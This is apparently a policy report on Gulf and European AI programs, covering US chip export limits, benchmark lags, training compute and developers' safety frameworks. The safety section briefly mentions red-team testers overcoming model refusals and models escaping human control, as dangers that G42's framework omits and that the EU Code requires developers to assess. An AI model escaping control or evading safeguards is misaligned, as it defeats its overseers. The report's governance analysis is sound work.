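A program gets as many chips as it can pay for, makers can deliver, or Washington allows, whichever number is smallest. A bust affects each limit differently. The table compares two hypothetical programs, one that needs export licenses and one that doesn't.

| Case | Can pay for | Makers can deliver | Washington allows | Program receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
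| Licensed program, boom | 100,000 | 60,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Licensed program, bust | 100,000 | 200,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Licensed program, bust and a larger license | 100,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Unlicensed program, boom | 20,000 | 60,000 | No limit | 20,000 |
| Unlicensed program, bust that halves chip prices | 40,000 | 200,000 | No limit | 40,000 |

The first program is in roughly Humain's position, though Humain probably couldn't pay for so many chips. More supply doesn't help the first program unless Washington also raises the limit. The second resembles a European program, which gains from lower prices as long as its budget survives. G42 would benefit most from better supply because it has money and needs no license, but only if the bust came before April 2027 or G42 kept its exemption after that.

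Washington would have good reasons to raise the limits. Nvidia and AMD would need customers, and BIS (2026) says in its press release on the November rule that the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". The UAE's matching investments would also be worth more to Washington if private investors had stopped building. But Washington might not count bankrupt American data centers that Abu Dhabi might buy cheaply to meet its promise, because the promise is about building infrastructure.

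Washington might instead keep chips at home. The July rule gives the UAE access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", which implies that American needs come first. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on sales to China, requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that making them for China won't take factory capacity from American customers. In 2025, the Senate passed a bill that would have given American buyers priority over China and other countries of concern, but Congress later dropped it.

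Rules of this kind are a response to scarcity, which a bust would normally relieve. If private orders fell by half, Washington would have little reason to hold back chips that nobody in America was buying. Scarcity could return if chipmakers closed production lines. It could also persist if the federal government bought chips for its own use, or if demand for AI stayed high but American companies could not raise capital. Those companies would still want the chips, and Washington might prefer to help them pay rather than allow exports.

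A bust would probably lead Washington to allow more sales to the Gulf, at least for the first year or two. Washington would probably keep its conditions on ownership and customers, because they come from the rivalry with China. Some evidence for this comes from November 2026, when BIS tightened its controls and kept the new limits despite a fall of more than 10% in chip makers' shares that month. A collapse in sales would put more pressure on officials than a fall in share prices, however.

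The people making these decisions may also care about things other than the chip industry's health. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although BIS issued it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If the White House decides such matters directly, a Gulf ruler's relationship with the president could matter more than Nvidia's sales. That relationship has helped the UAE so far, but it may help less under a Congress that many expect to examine chip policy closely, according to Morrison Foerster. G42's next test comes only three months after that Congress meets.

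### Other sources of chips

The easiest alternative to Nvidia is another American company. *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that G42 was looking to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm for part of its Abu Dhabi campus in 2025. Humain already uses AMD. Buying from several companies can lower prices and shorten waiting times, but it doesn't remove the need for licenses, which all four suppliers must get from the same office.

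South Korean and European companies design AI chips too, but most of these chips are for running models, not for training the largest ones. American export rules can also apply to them if they are powerful enough and made with American technology.

Gulf states could try to develop their own chips. MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026) puts the region's semiconductor projects at $833 million, about a two-thousandth of the $1.68 trillion worldwide. The projects focus on design and assembly, so a factory elsewhere would still have to make the chips. A bust could help these projects hire engineers, but they wouldn't supply a frontier data center for many years.

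The remaining alternative is China, whose best-known AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. Their main attraction is that Washington couldn't block a delivery. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. A Gulf company that bought them would risk its access to Nvidia chips, and G42, an Emirati AI company, has already removed its Huawei equipment to protect that access.

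Huawei also has few chips to spare. Chinese developers have been renting Nvidia chips abroad, which they would have less reason to do if domestic ones were good and plentiful. A private bust in America might not free up many more Huawei chips, because the Chinese government supplies more than half of China's AI investment and could keep buying. A modest number of Chinese chips might be good enough for a Gulf state that mainly wants to run existing open models. A state that wants to train a frontier model would be giving up American chips that are better and more plentiful.

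Gulf states gain more from threatening to buy Chinese chips than from buying them. Saudi Arabia still has Huawei equipment in its phone network, so American officials can believe that it might buy Huawei's AI chips if they denied it Nvidia's. G42 has largely given up that option and would struggle to regain it after selling a majority stake to an American company.

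## How far their models are from the frontier

A program that has chips and permission to use them must still train a good model. Mistral Large 4, Europe's strongest model, scored 26 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in early December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading American model, had scored 65 the month before. Mistral is probably six months to a year behind. That is surprisingly close for a developer with so few chips, and much of the reason is that followers can learn from the leaders. Mistral or a Gulf developer would lose that advantage if it ever caught up.

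### Scores on one index

The current version of the index, 5.0, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language model designs lists Large 4's scores as about 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general knowledge, 19 for coding and 13 for science. Most of the tests use English text, so excellence in Arabic does not raise a model's score, and neither does Mistral's training of Large 4 on more than 160 languages.

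Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index, which puts models released years apart on one scale. It estimates each model's ability from the questions the model got right and their difficulty. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the index on December 3 to compare the leading closed and open-weight models. The Mistral scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

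| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index 5.0 | Progress Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | 65 | 368 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Moonshot, China | Unclear | 337 |
| Ergo (open-weight) | Amazon, United States | Unclear | 323 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open-weight) | Mistral, France | 26 | Unclear |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (open-weight) | Mistral, France | 5 | Unclear |
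| K2 Horizon (open-weight) | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | Unclear | Unclear |
| Falcon-H1 (open-weight) | TII, Abu Dhabi | Unclear | Unclear |
| ALLaM | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Unclear |

K2 Horizon, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), has scores on older versions of the index. It scored 47 at its launch on September 3, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). South Korea's Motif 3 had also scored 47 in August, probably on much the same tests. By late October, K2 Horizon's score was 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. The score fell because the tests got harder. Version 5.0 is harder still, so the 31 doesn't put K2 Horizon ahead of Mistral's 26.

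Falcon-H1 and ALLaM would probably score very low. The largest Falcon-H1, from 2025, has 34 billion parameters, a thirtieth as many as Large 4, and even Mistral's Medium 3.5 scored only 5 points.

Mistral describes Large 4 more favourably, claiming that no Western open model is better (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, points out that this leaves out the strongest open models, which are Chinese, and that Large 4 came tenth of 23 models in one comparison on the index. Mistral also made the claim in October, before Amazon released Ergo.

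Large 4 does better in coding. It scored 48% on a separate Artificial Analysis index of coding agents, effectively tied with GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open model, while using 47% fewer tokens per task. That could save a lot of money for a customer who pays by the token. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Large 4's code to that of three Chinese open models, but 78% of the time they chose Claude Opus 5.5's code over Large 4's.

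Mistral's record in cybersecurity is harder to judge. The company reports the highest score of any model on a test of reproducing and fixing real software flaws, but Maier explains that several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task. On the broader cyber index, Mistral's own chart shows two other models ahead of it.

### From points to months

Raschka measures a model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched its score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. A follower's lag grows by one day each day until its next release, so Moonshot's had reached 93 days by December 3. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

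Other measures give longer lags, depending on what they test:

- Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
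- *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

The difference between public and private tests matters most for Mistral and the Gulf developers. A developer can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. Customers' problems are more like a private test, so the longer lag on private tests is probably closer to what customers would notice.

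All these figures describe the best open models, which are mostly Chinese. Large 4 ranks below those models overall, so it must be more than three months behind the frontier. A reasonable guess is six months to a year, with coding closer to six months and science more than a year behind. K2 Horizon is probably about a year behind. Its developers report strong results in using software tools but name expert-level science as its main weakness.

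### Trained from scratch or adapted

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters and adjusts them as the model predicts the next token in trillions of tokens of text. This uses most of the compute and gives the model most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A developer that adapts someone else's open weights skips most or all of pretraining.

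Abu Dhabi's K2 Think shows how much this saves. MBZUAI and G42 launched it in September 2025 as a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers (MBZUAI, 2025). They built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (Dataconomy, *MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5*, 2025). It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

Alibaba pretrained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so this comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations (10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). K2 Think's developers got this model for free, then trained it further on worked solutions and on problems whose answers a computer can check. In use, K2 Think also made a plan before answering and chose between several attempts.

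Cerebras, an American company that makes chips the size of a dinner plate, supplied the hardware that ran the finished model. These chips make a reasoning model much faster, so users don't wait minutes for an answer, but they don't add to its knowledge. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that no contract seems to have prevented this combination of a Chinese model and American hardware.

MBZUAI said that K2 Think outperformed reasoning models 20 times its size. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this within days. They found that K2 Think's training data included some of the test problems, and that it had several attempts in the comparison while its rivals had one.

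The university then quickly moved away from Qwen. K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI (2026) announced in January, used the university's own base model. By autumn that version was out of date, and Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* recommends K2 Horizon instead. According to the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), the university trained this successor from scratch on 17 trillion tokens. It has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for each token, which keeps the cost down.

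Even a model trained from scratch can depend heavily on other developers' work. The smaller K2 Horizon models copy the depth and width of Alibaba's Qwen 3, and the largest follows a design that DeepSeek published. AI models wrote or rewrote about 10 trillion tokens of the family's training data. Borrowing designs is normal, and nobody can withdraw a design once it's public, but a developer that relies on other people's ideas usually gets them late.

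The other developers have used both approaches:

- **Mistral** trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centers, and advertises this to customers who want to know where a model came from.
- **TII** has trained its main Falcon models from scratch since 2023.
- **The Saudi data agency** that created ALLaM started most of its early versions from Meta's Llama 2, added Arabic to the vocabulary and continued training on Arabic and English text.

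For a ministry that wants a model with good Arabic, adapting an existing one is usually the better use of money. Adaptation also works well for a narrow field such as tax law, where a small team with the right documents can produce a model that outperforms a much larger general one.

Adapting another company's published weights is a poor way to take the lead. Anyone can adapt the same weights, including the company that made them, which may already be training something better. Weaknesses in the base model's knowledge are also expensive to fix later. And if Alibaba stopped publishing weights, a program that had only adapted them would have little idea how to make its own. Adaptation can be good practice for a new team, though. MBZUAI, for example, went from K2 Think to K2 Horizon in a year.

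### What the chips allow

The compute available for a training run is the number of chips, times the top speed of each chip, times the length of the run, times the share of that top speed achieved in training, which is often around 40%.

Mistral's data center near Paris has 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026). Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A 90-day run lasts 7.8 million seconds, so at 40% of top speed the whole site could do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

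A large EU gigafactory at full size would have at least 100,000 H100 equivalents, which could do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Assuming 100,000 GB300s instead would give 7.8 × 10²⁶, far too high for the EU's minimum, because an H100 is only about 40% as fast as a GB300.

Developers of the leading late-2026 models don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest runs have since grown four- or fivefold a year, as they did for most of the past decade, they would now be around 3 × 10²⁷. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, but a run of that size is physically plausible. At Mistral's ratio of chips to power, a 1-gigawatt site would complete it in a little under four months, and the United States has many times that capacity.

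| Chips | Operations in 90 days | Time for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public third of a large gigafactory (33,000 H100 equivalents) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 7 years |
| Mistral's site near Paris (13,800 GB300s) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7 years |
| G42's or Humain's first license (35,000 GB300s) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 years |
| Whole large gigafactory (100,000 H100 equivalents) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 years |
| Mistral's goal for the end of 2027 (200 MW, about 63,000 GB300s) | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 years |
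| 1-gigawatt site (about 310,000 GB300s) | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | Under 4 months |

These figures are generous because they assume that each owner uses every chip for training and none to serve customers. Mistral's 200 megawatts would also be spread across Europe, and training one model at several distant sites is harder than training it at one. Stargate UAE comes closest to the necessary size among the planned sites outside the United States that the Gulf and European programs talk about, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

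The programs have so far used much less than this. Training K2 Horizon on 17 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 1% of what G42's 35,000 licensed chips could do in 90 days. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen 2026) reports that Large 4 was trained for about two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips, though Maier gives 3,800. Those chips could do up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

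Mistral probably used fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train Large 4. The model has 49 billion active parameters, so that many operations would cover about 70 trillion tokens, more than three times what any K2 Horizon model was trained on. If so, either the chips ran well below 40% of their top speed or Mistral spent much of the time on something other than pretraining. Even so, its Paris site would allow a run at least five times as large as Large 4's.

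Abu Dhabi's models have fallen much further behind in compute than in quality. TII's Falcon 180B, from 2023, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, almost a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of that year. K2 Horizon used less compute than Falcon 180B, and about a thousandth of the likely figure for a leading model in late 2026. It is still far better than Falcon 180B, because developers everywhere have learned to get better results from the same amount of compute.

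A shortage of chips is only part of what holds the emirate back. It has also let American companies use most of the new ones. If a bust left those companies' data centers unused, the emirate would have a reason to use more of the chips itself, though Washington might not agree.

### What money doesn't buy quickly

A government that bought 300,000 chips would still need people who have run a training job of that size. Much of what these people know is about what goes wrong. The K2 team found, for example, that a method for teaching mathematics made its smallest model give nearly the same answers every time, so the team had to alternate mathematics with coding. Long training on complex tasks made other small models repeat themselves in loops. A new team loses weeks to each problem like this, and at the largest scale one can waste a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A bust would make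 experienced people available to hire, but they would need about a year to build a working team.

The leaders also keep many of their methods secret, but the followers have helped each other by sharing theirs. MBZUAI (2026) released K2 Horizon with its data, code and training methods, and the technical report also covers failed attempts. A government could learn from this how to build a model like K2 Horizon, but not one like Claude Fable 5.2.

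Feedback from users is another advantage. In the three weeks between Large 4's preview and its final release, Mistral combined customers' feedback with more reinforcement learning, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. A developer with few customers has less feedback to use, and a leading lab has vastly more than Mistral. Government orders would help a state program get more, provided that officials used the product and let the developer study the results.

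The last advantage may grow fastest. Leading labs use their own strongest models, including unreleased ones, to write code, design experiments and find errors. A state program can narrow the gap by renting the released versions, but it can lose access suddenly, as the American cutoff of June 2026 showed. It could then fall back on open models that are several months older. If AI systems do more of the research, a lag of that length will leave a program further behind than it does now.

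Interconnects AI describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Money can help open models catch up faster, but most of the leaders' advantages come from already being at the frontier.

### How long the leaders would have to stand still

The gap looks very different when measured by scores than by compute. By scores, Mistral is six months to a year behind the leaders. If the leaders stopped improving, Mistral would need that long to catch up at their recent pace, or one to two years at half that pace. K2 Horizon's developers would need about a year at the full pace and two years at half. Followers can sometimes improve faster than the leaders did because they know what is possible. K2 Horizon scored 30 points more than its predecessor, which had come out less than a year before.

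Every program needs longer to catch up when the gap is measured by compute. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. Mistral's Paris site could then match the December 2026 frontier in a 90-day training run after about three years. A large gigafactory could do so after about two, but it won't reach full size before 2029, so the frontier would have to stand still for a similar length of time. If chip prices halved and Mistral bought twice as many, it would catch up only about seven months sooner.

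The two answers differ because today's followers learn from the leaders. They read the leaders' papers, test their products, use published designs and sometimes train on text that stronger models wrote. This is how Mistral can be less than a year behind with perhaps a hundredth of the compute. If the leaders stood still, the followers could keep learning from them only until they caught up. Methods would also improve more slowly than assumed, since the leaders discover many of them. One to three years is therefore a fair range for catching up, but Mistral would need more chips and its own discoveries to move ahead.

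TII and Humain would take longer because they would first have to start a different kind of project. Their models, Falcon-H1 and ALLaM, are small and built for other purposes. If either government wanted to compete soon, it would do better to give chips to the K2 team or to a partner such as Cohere.

A standstill would also begin later than the bust. Labs often have finished models they haven't released, as Raschka concedes, and could publish them for months after the last training run.

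Google and Meta can pay for training from their own income, so neither a mild repricing nor a closing of capital markets would stop them. Only a collapse in demand might stop all the leaders for a year or more, and it might not. Chips that normally serve customers would be idle, and their owners could train on them for little more than the price of electricity. A company that expected demand to return would have good reason to keep training. Most companies would probably still train less, because research staff and new data cost money and shareholders would want savings. But a slower pace is much more likely than three years without progress, and it would help the followers much less.

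Even if American companies stopped improving their models entirely, European and Gulf programs would still have to compete with Chinese developers. Moonshot is only about three months behind the American frontier and, at its recent pace, would catch up by the spring of 2027, long before Mistral or MBZUAI could. A bust that hit only American companies would therefore be more likely to put China in the lead than Europe or the Gulf. If private money also left Chinese AI, Beijing could replace much of it.

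## The safety practices of these developers

The closer a state-backed developer gets to the frontier, the more it matters how it would handle a dangerous model. Of the five main European and Gulf developers, only Abu Dhabi's G42 appears to have published a frontier safety framework, and there is little public evidence that G42 follows it. Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) promised frameworks in 2024 but missed the deadline, while the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and Saudi Arabia's Humain never promised one.

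| | G42 | Mistral | TII | MBZUAI | Humain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published danger thresholds | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tests for severe dangers before release | Promised | Little evidence | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outside testers | Yearly outside review promised | Little evidence | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Report with each model | Yearly report promised | Unclear | Unclear | Technical report for K2 Horizon | Unclear |
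| Incident reports | Internal response plan promised | Unclear, but EU law may require them | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Protection of weights | Four security levels | Publishes Large 4's weights | Publishes Falcon's weights | Publishes K2 Horizon's weights | Unclear |
| Rule for withholding weights | Partial | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

"Promised" means that G42 has made a written commitment, whether or not outsiders have seen the result. Most of Mistral's entries rely on the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its reviewers, who had evidence up to June 3, 2026, found little or no material from Mistral on testing for severe dangers. Mistral does publish rules on narrower problems. For example, Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to developing and maintaining its models in ways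 that help prevent child sexual abuse.

The "unclear" entries aren't evidence of bad practice. Humain's ALLaM is probably too weak to help an attacker much, so Humain may have little to test for yet. Because K2 Horizon's data and code are published, outsiders can examine it far more thoroughly than they can examine Claude or Gemini, but only after the release, when MBZUAI can no longer take the model back.

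G42 and Humain also have to meet American security conditions to get chips. Those conditions mainly control who uses the chips, not what a model trained on them can do.

### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, lists G42, TII and Mistral among the 16. Four more companies joined later. MBZUAI did not join, and Humain didn't exist until 2025.

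*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable", and explain what it would do if a model reached one. It would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

The companies were to publish frameworks containing these rules by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. G42 announced its framework that month. The French company Mistral did not publish one.

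METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 of the 20 signatories to the commitments had published a framework by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names Mistral and TII among those that had not. Samsung, which led Mistral's latest funding round, signed the commitments and is also missing from METR's list of signatories with frameworks.

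The commitments are voluntary, and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. Mistral or TII would have a fair reason not to run expensive tests if, as they could argue, their models weren't dangerous enough to need a framework in early 2025. That wouldn't explain the missing thresholds, which are meant to settle in advance when a model would become dangerous enough.

### How G42's framework works

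G42 wrote its framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It covers two dangers:

- **Biological threats:** a model reaches the threshold if it would enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, or help to design new weapons that could do much more damage.
- **Offensive cybersecurity:** a model reaches the threshold if it could automate powerful cyberattacks that cause critical damage.

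G42 says it may add thresholds for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. Until it does, its thresholds don't cover a model that escapes human control, one of the dangers that worry the leading labs most.

G42 starts by testing its models on inexpensive public and in-house benchmarks. If a model does worse on the relevant public tests than another developer's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own is below it too. Suppose evaluators have shown that another developer's model, which scores 60 on a biology test, can't help an amateur make a weapon. A G42 model that scores 50 would then need no more testing, while one that scores 65 might.

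If the first tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 studies the model in depth. Testers fine-tune it, give it tools and try to overcome its refusals, so they don't underestimate what an attacker could get out of it. They may also test in Arabic or Hindi if the model is meant for those languages. This is sensible because safeguards that work in English can be weaker in other languages.

The presumption saves money, but it requires a harmless model for comparison. In 2026, leading developers restricted some of their models because of what those models could do. If a G42 model came close to the frontier, every more capable model might be dangerous. The presumption would then stop working when thorough testing mattered most.

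#### What G42 would do about a dangerous model

G42 has two sets of safeguards with four levels each. One set stops customers from misusing a model, and the other stops thieves from taking its weights.

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures, and G42 may publish the weights |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful attacks | Theft is highly unlikely |
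| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts to misuse the model | Resists concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | Resists concerted attempts with state support | Resists concerted attempts with state support |

G42 describes the goals of the top two security levels in nearly the same words, so it's hard to tell what protection a model would gain by moving from level 3 to level 4. Under the framework, G42 will also wait until a model reaches the first threshold before defining a more advanced one that requires stronger safeguards, such as level 3. This is reasonable while progress is slow, but if one model passed both thresholds at once, G42 would have to define the second after the model already existed.

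G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't provide the necessary protection against misuse, and must pause work on making the model more capable if it can't provide the necessary security. The requirement to restrict deployment leaves room for judgment, since G42 could still supply the model to a few customers, but the requirement to pause is firmer. For example, if a model passed the biology threshold, G42 would have to secure its weights before training a stronger version, even if a customer was waiting.

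A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. According to the text METR quotes, its four members are two executives who manage responsible AI, one who manages technology risk, and the company's top lawyer. They review the most capable models, investigate violations and take serious ones to G42's executive leadership committee, which also approves changes to the framework. All four members work for G42, so they answer to people who want to sell the models they review.

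In a February 2025 press release, G42 promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report. It planned to introduce the framework in three phases, the last starting after 12 months. If the 12 months ran from the announcement, the final phase began in February 2026. G42 has also set up a leaderboard that compares models on cyber, chemical and biological risks, according to Finance Middle East. The best evidence that the framework works would be a report of what G42 found when it tested one of its own models and what it did as a result.

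It is also unclear how much of Abu Dhabi's AI G42's framework covers. G42 launched K2 Think jointly with MBZUAI, but the emirate's strongest model, K2 Horizon, comes from the university, which did not sign the Seoul commitments. The framework may therefore not cover the model most likely to need it first.

### What EU law requires of Mistral

Mistral may not have kept its voluntary promise, but it is the only one of the five headquartered in the EU, where the AI Act applies. The Act has two sets of duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks.

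The first set applies to models trained with more than roughly 10²³ operations, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Developers must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Large 4 is far above this threshold.

The second set of duties applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test for severe dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

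Mistral's Large 4 may or may not have passed 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold for the stricter duties. It did if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens, and the chips Mistral reportedly used could have handled up to twice that many. The next model would pass the threshold if its training made serious use of Mistral's data center near Paris, because the whole site could perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over a week.

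#### The Code of Practice

The Act is vague about how to meet these duties, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, but one that doesn't sign must show this some other way. Mistral has signed, according to an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to models with systemic risk. It covers much of what the companies promised in Seoul, in more detail:

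- The developer must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. G42's thresholds cover the third and part of the first.
- It must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.
- It must do a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, with tests good enough to bring out what the model can really do.
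- It can proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.
- It must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, and update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable.
- It must report serious incidents, within two days for the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure.

Signatories give their safety frameworks to the AI Office but don't have to publish the whole text. Mistral may therefore have a framework that outside reviewers can't see. An unpublished framework would satisfy the regulator, but customers and researchers couldn't check whether Mistral follows it, and Mistral would not have fulfilled the Seoul promise to publish.

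#### What the AI Office can do

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

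For a company with revenue below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, or half a percent of the €3 billion Mistral raised in September. An order to withdraw its main model would hurt Mistral much more. But withdrawal works badly for open-weight models, because everyone who had downloaded Large 4 could keep using and copying it after Mistral stopped offering it. So nearly all the value of regulating a company like Mistral comes from what happens before release.

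### When the same law reaches Gulf models

The Code is for developers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. It doesn't matter where the chips are. EU law would cover a model that Canada's Cohere trained in Humain's data center and sold in Berlin, but not ALLaM if Humain offered it only to Saudi ministries.

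K2 Horizon is a harder case. Its largest version took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is 24 times the lower threshold but about a quarter of the upper one. Letting Europeans download the weights for free may count as putting the model on the market, but the law covers only commercial activity, and a university might argue that it is not engaged in any. Free and open-source models are exempt from the Code's transparency chapter unless they pose systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The copyright chapter has no such exemption.

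K2 Think probably created even fewer duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. K2 Think's developers almost certainly used far less than that to adapt Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

No Gulf developer therefore seems close to facing the stricter duties, partly because the limit is getting out of date. EU legislators agreed on 10²⁵ operations in 2023, when only the leading models exceeded it. If better methods have since cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, K2 Horizon's 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations would be equivalent to about 6.5 × 10²⁵ in 2023, well over the limit.

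The Commission can change the limit or designate K2 Horizon individually. Until it does, MBZUAI can publish models much more capable than those the legislators had in mind without showing the AI Office any test for severe dangers.

### How independent reviewers rate them

The two most useful ratings measure different things, and neither covers all five developers. The Future of Life Institute rates companies' overall behavior. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Stelling and colleagues, most of them from SaferAI, rate only the text of published safety frameworks, scoring each on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

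| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (0–4.3) | Stelling and colleagues (0–100%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% |
| G42 | Not rated | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% |
| Naver | Not rated | 10% |
| Cohere | Not rated | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No framework |
| TII | Not rated | No framework |

#### Mistral's last place

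Mistral came last of the nine, with an F in five areas and a D- for sharing information. Some of those grades reflect missing documents. Mistral has no published framework, so it could hardly have done well in that area, whatever its engineers do in private. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral and three other companies also didn't answer the institute's survey.

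Other grades reflect Mistral's opinions. The reviewers found it the most dismissive of the nine companies about the risks of frontier AI, and Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against those risks. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated will get a poor mark for existential safety from people who disagree.

Neither point explains why Mistral, like DeepSeek, did much worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks from Stanford University, the Center for AI Safety and others. These benchmarks test how models behave, for example when someone asks for harmful help, so Mistral's safety record is weak and not just missing. Mistral's Large 4 came out after the June cutoff for evidence and might have scored better.

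#### G42's third place

G42's score is harder to interpret. It ranked third of 12, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta, and its 38% for governance was second to Anthropic's 49%. According to METR, G42's framework is also one of six that contain all nine elements METR looks for, including conditions for stopping both development and deployment.

But SaferAI, which employed the graders, had helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check their work. Still, SaferAI's help may have made it easier for G42 to score well.

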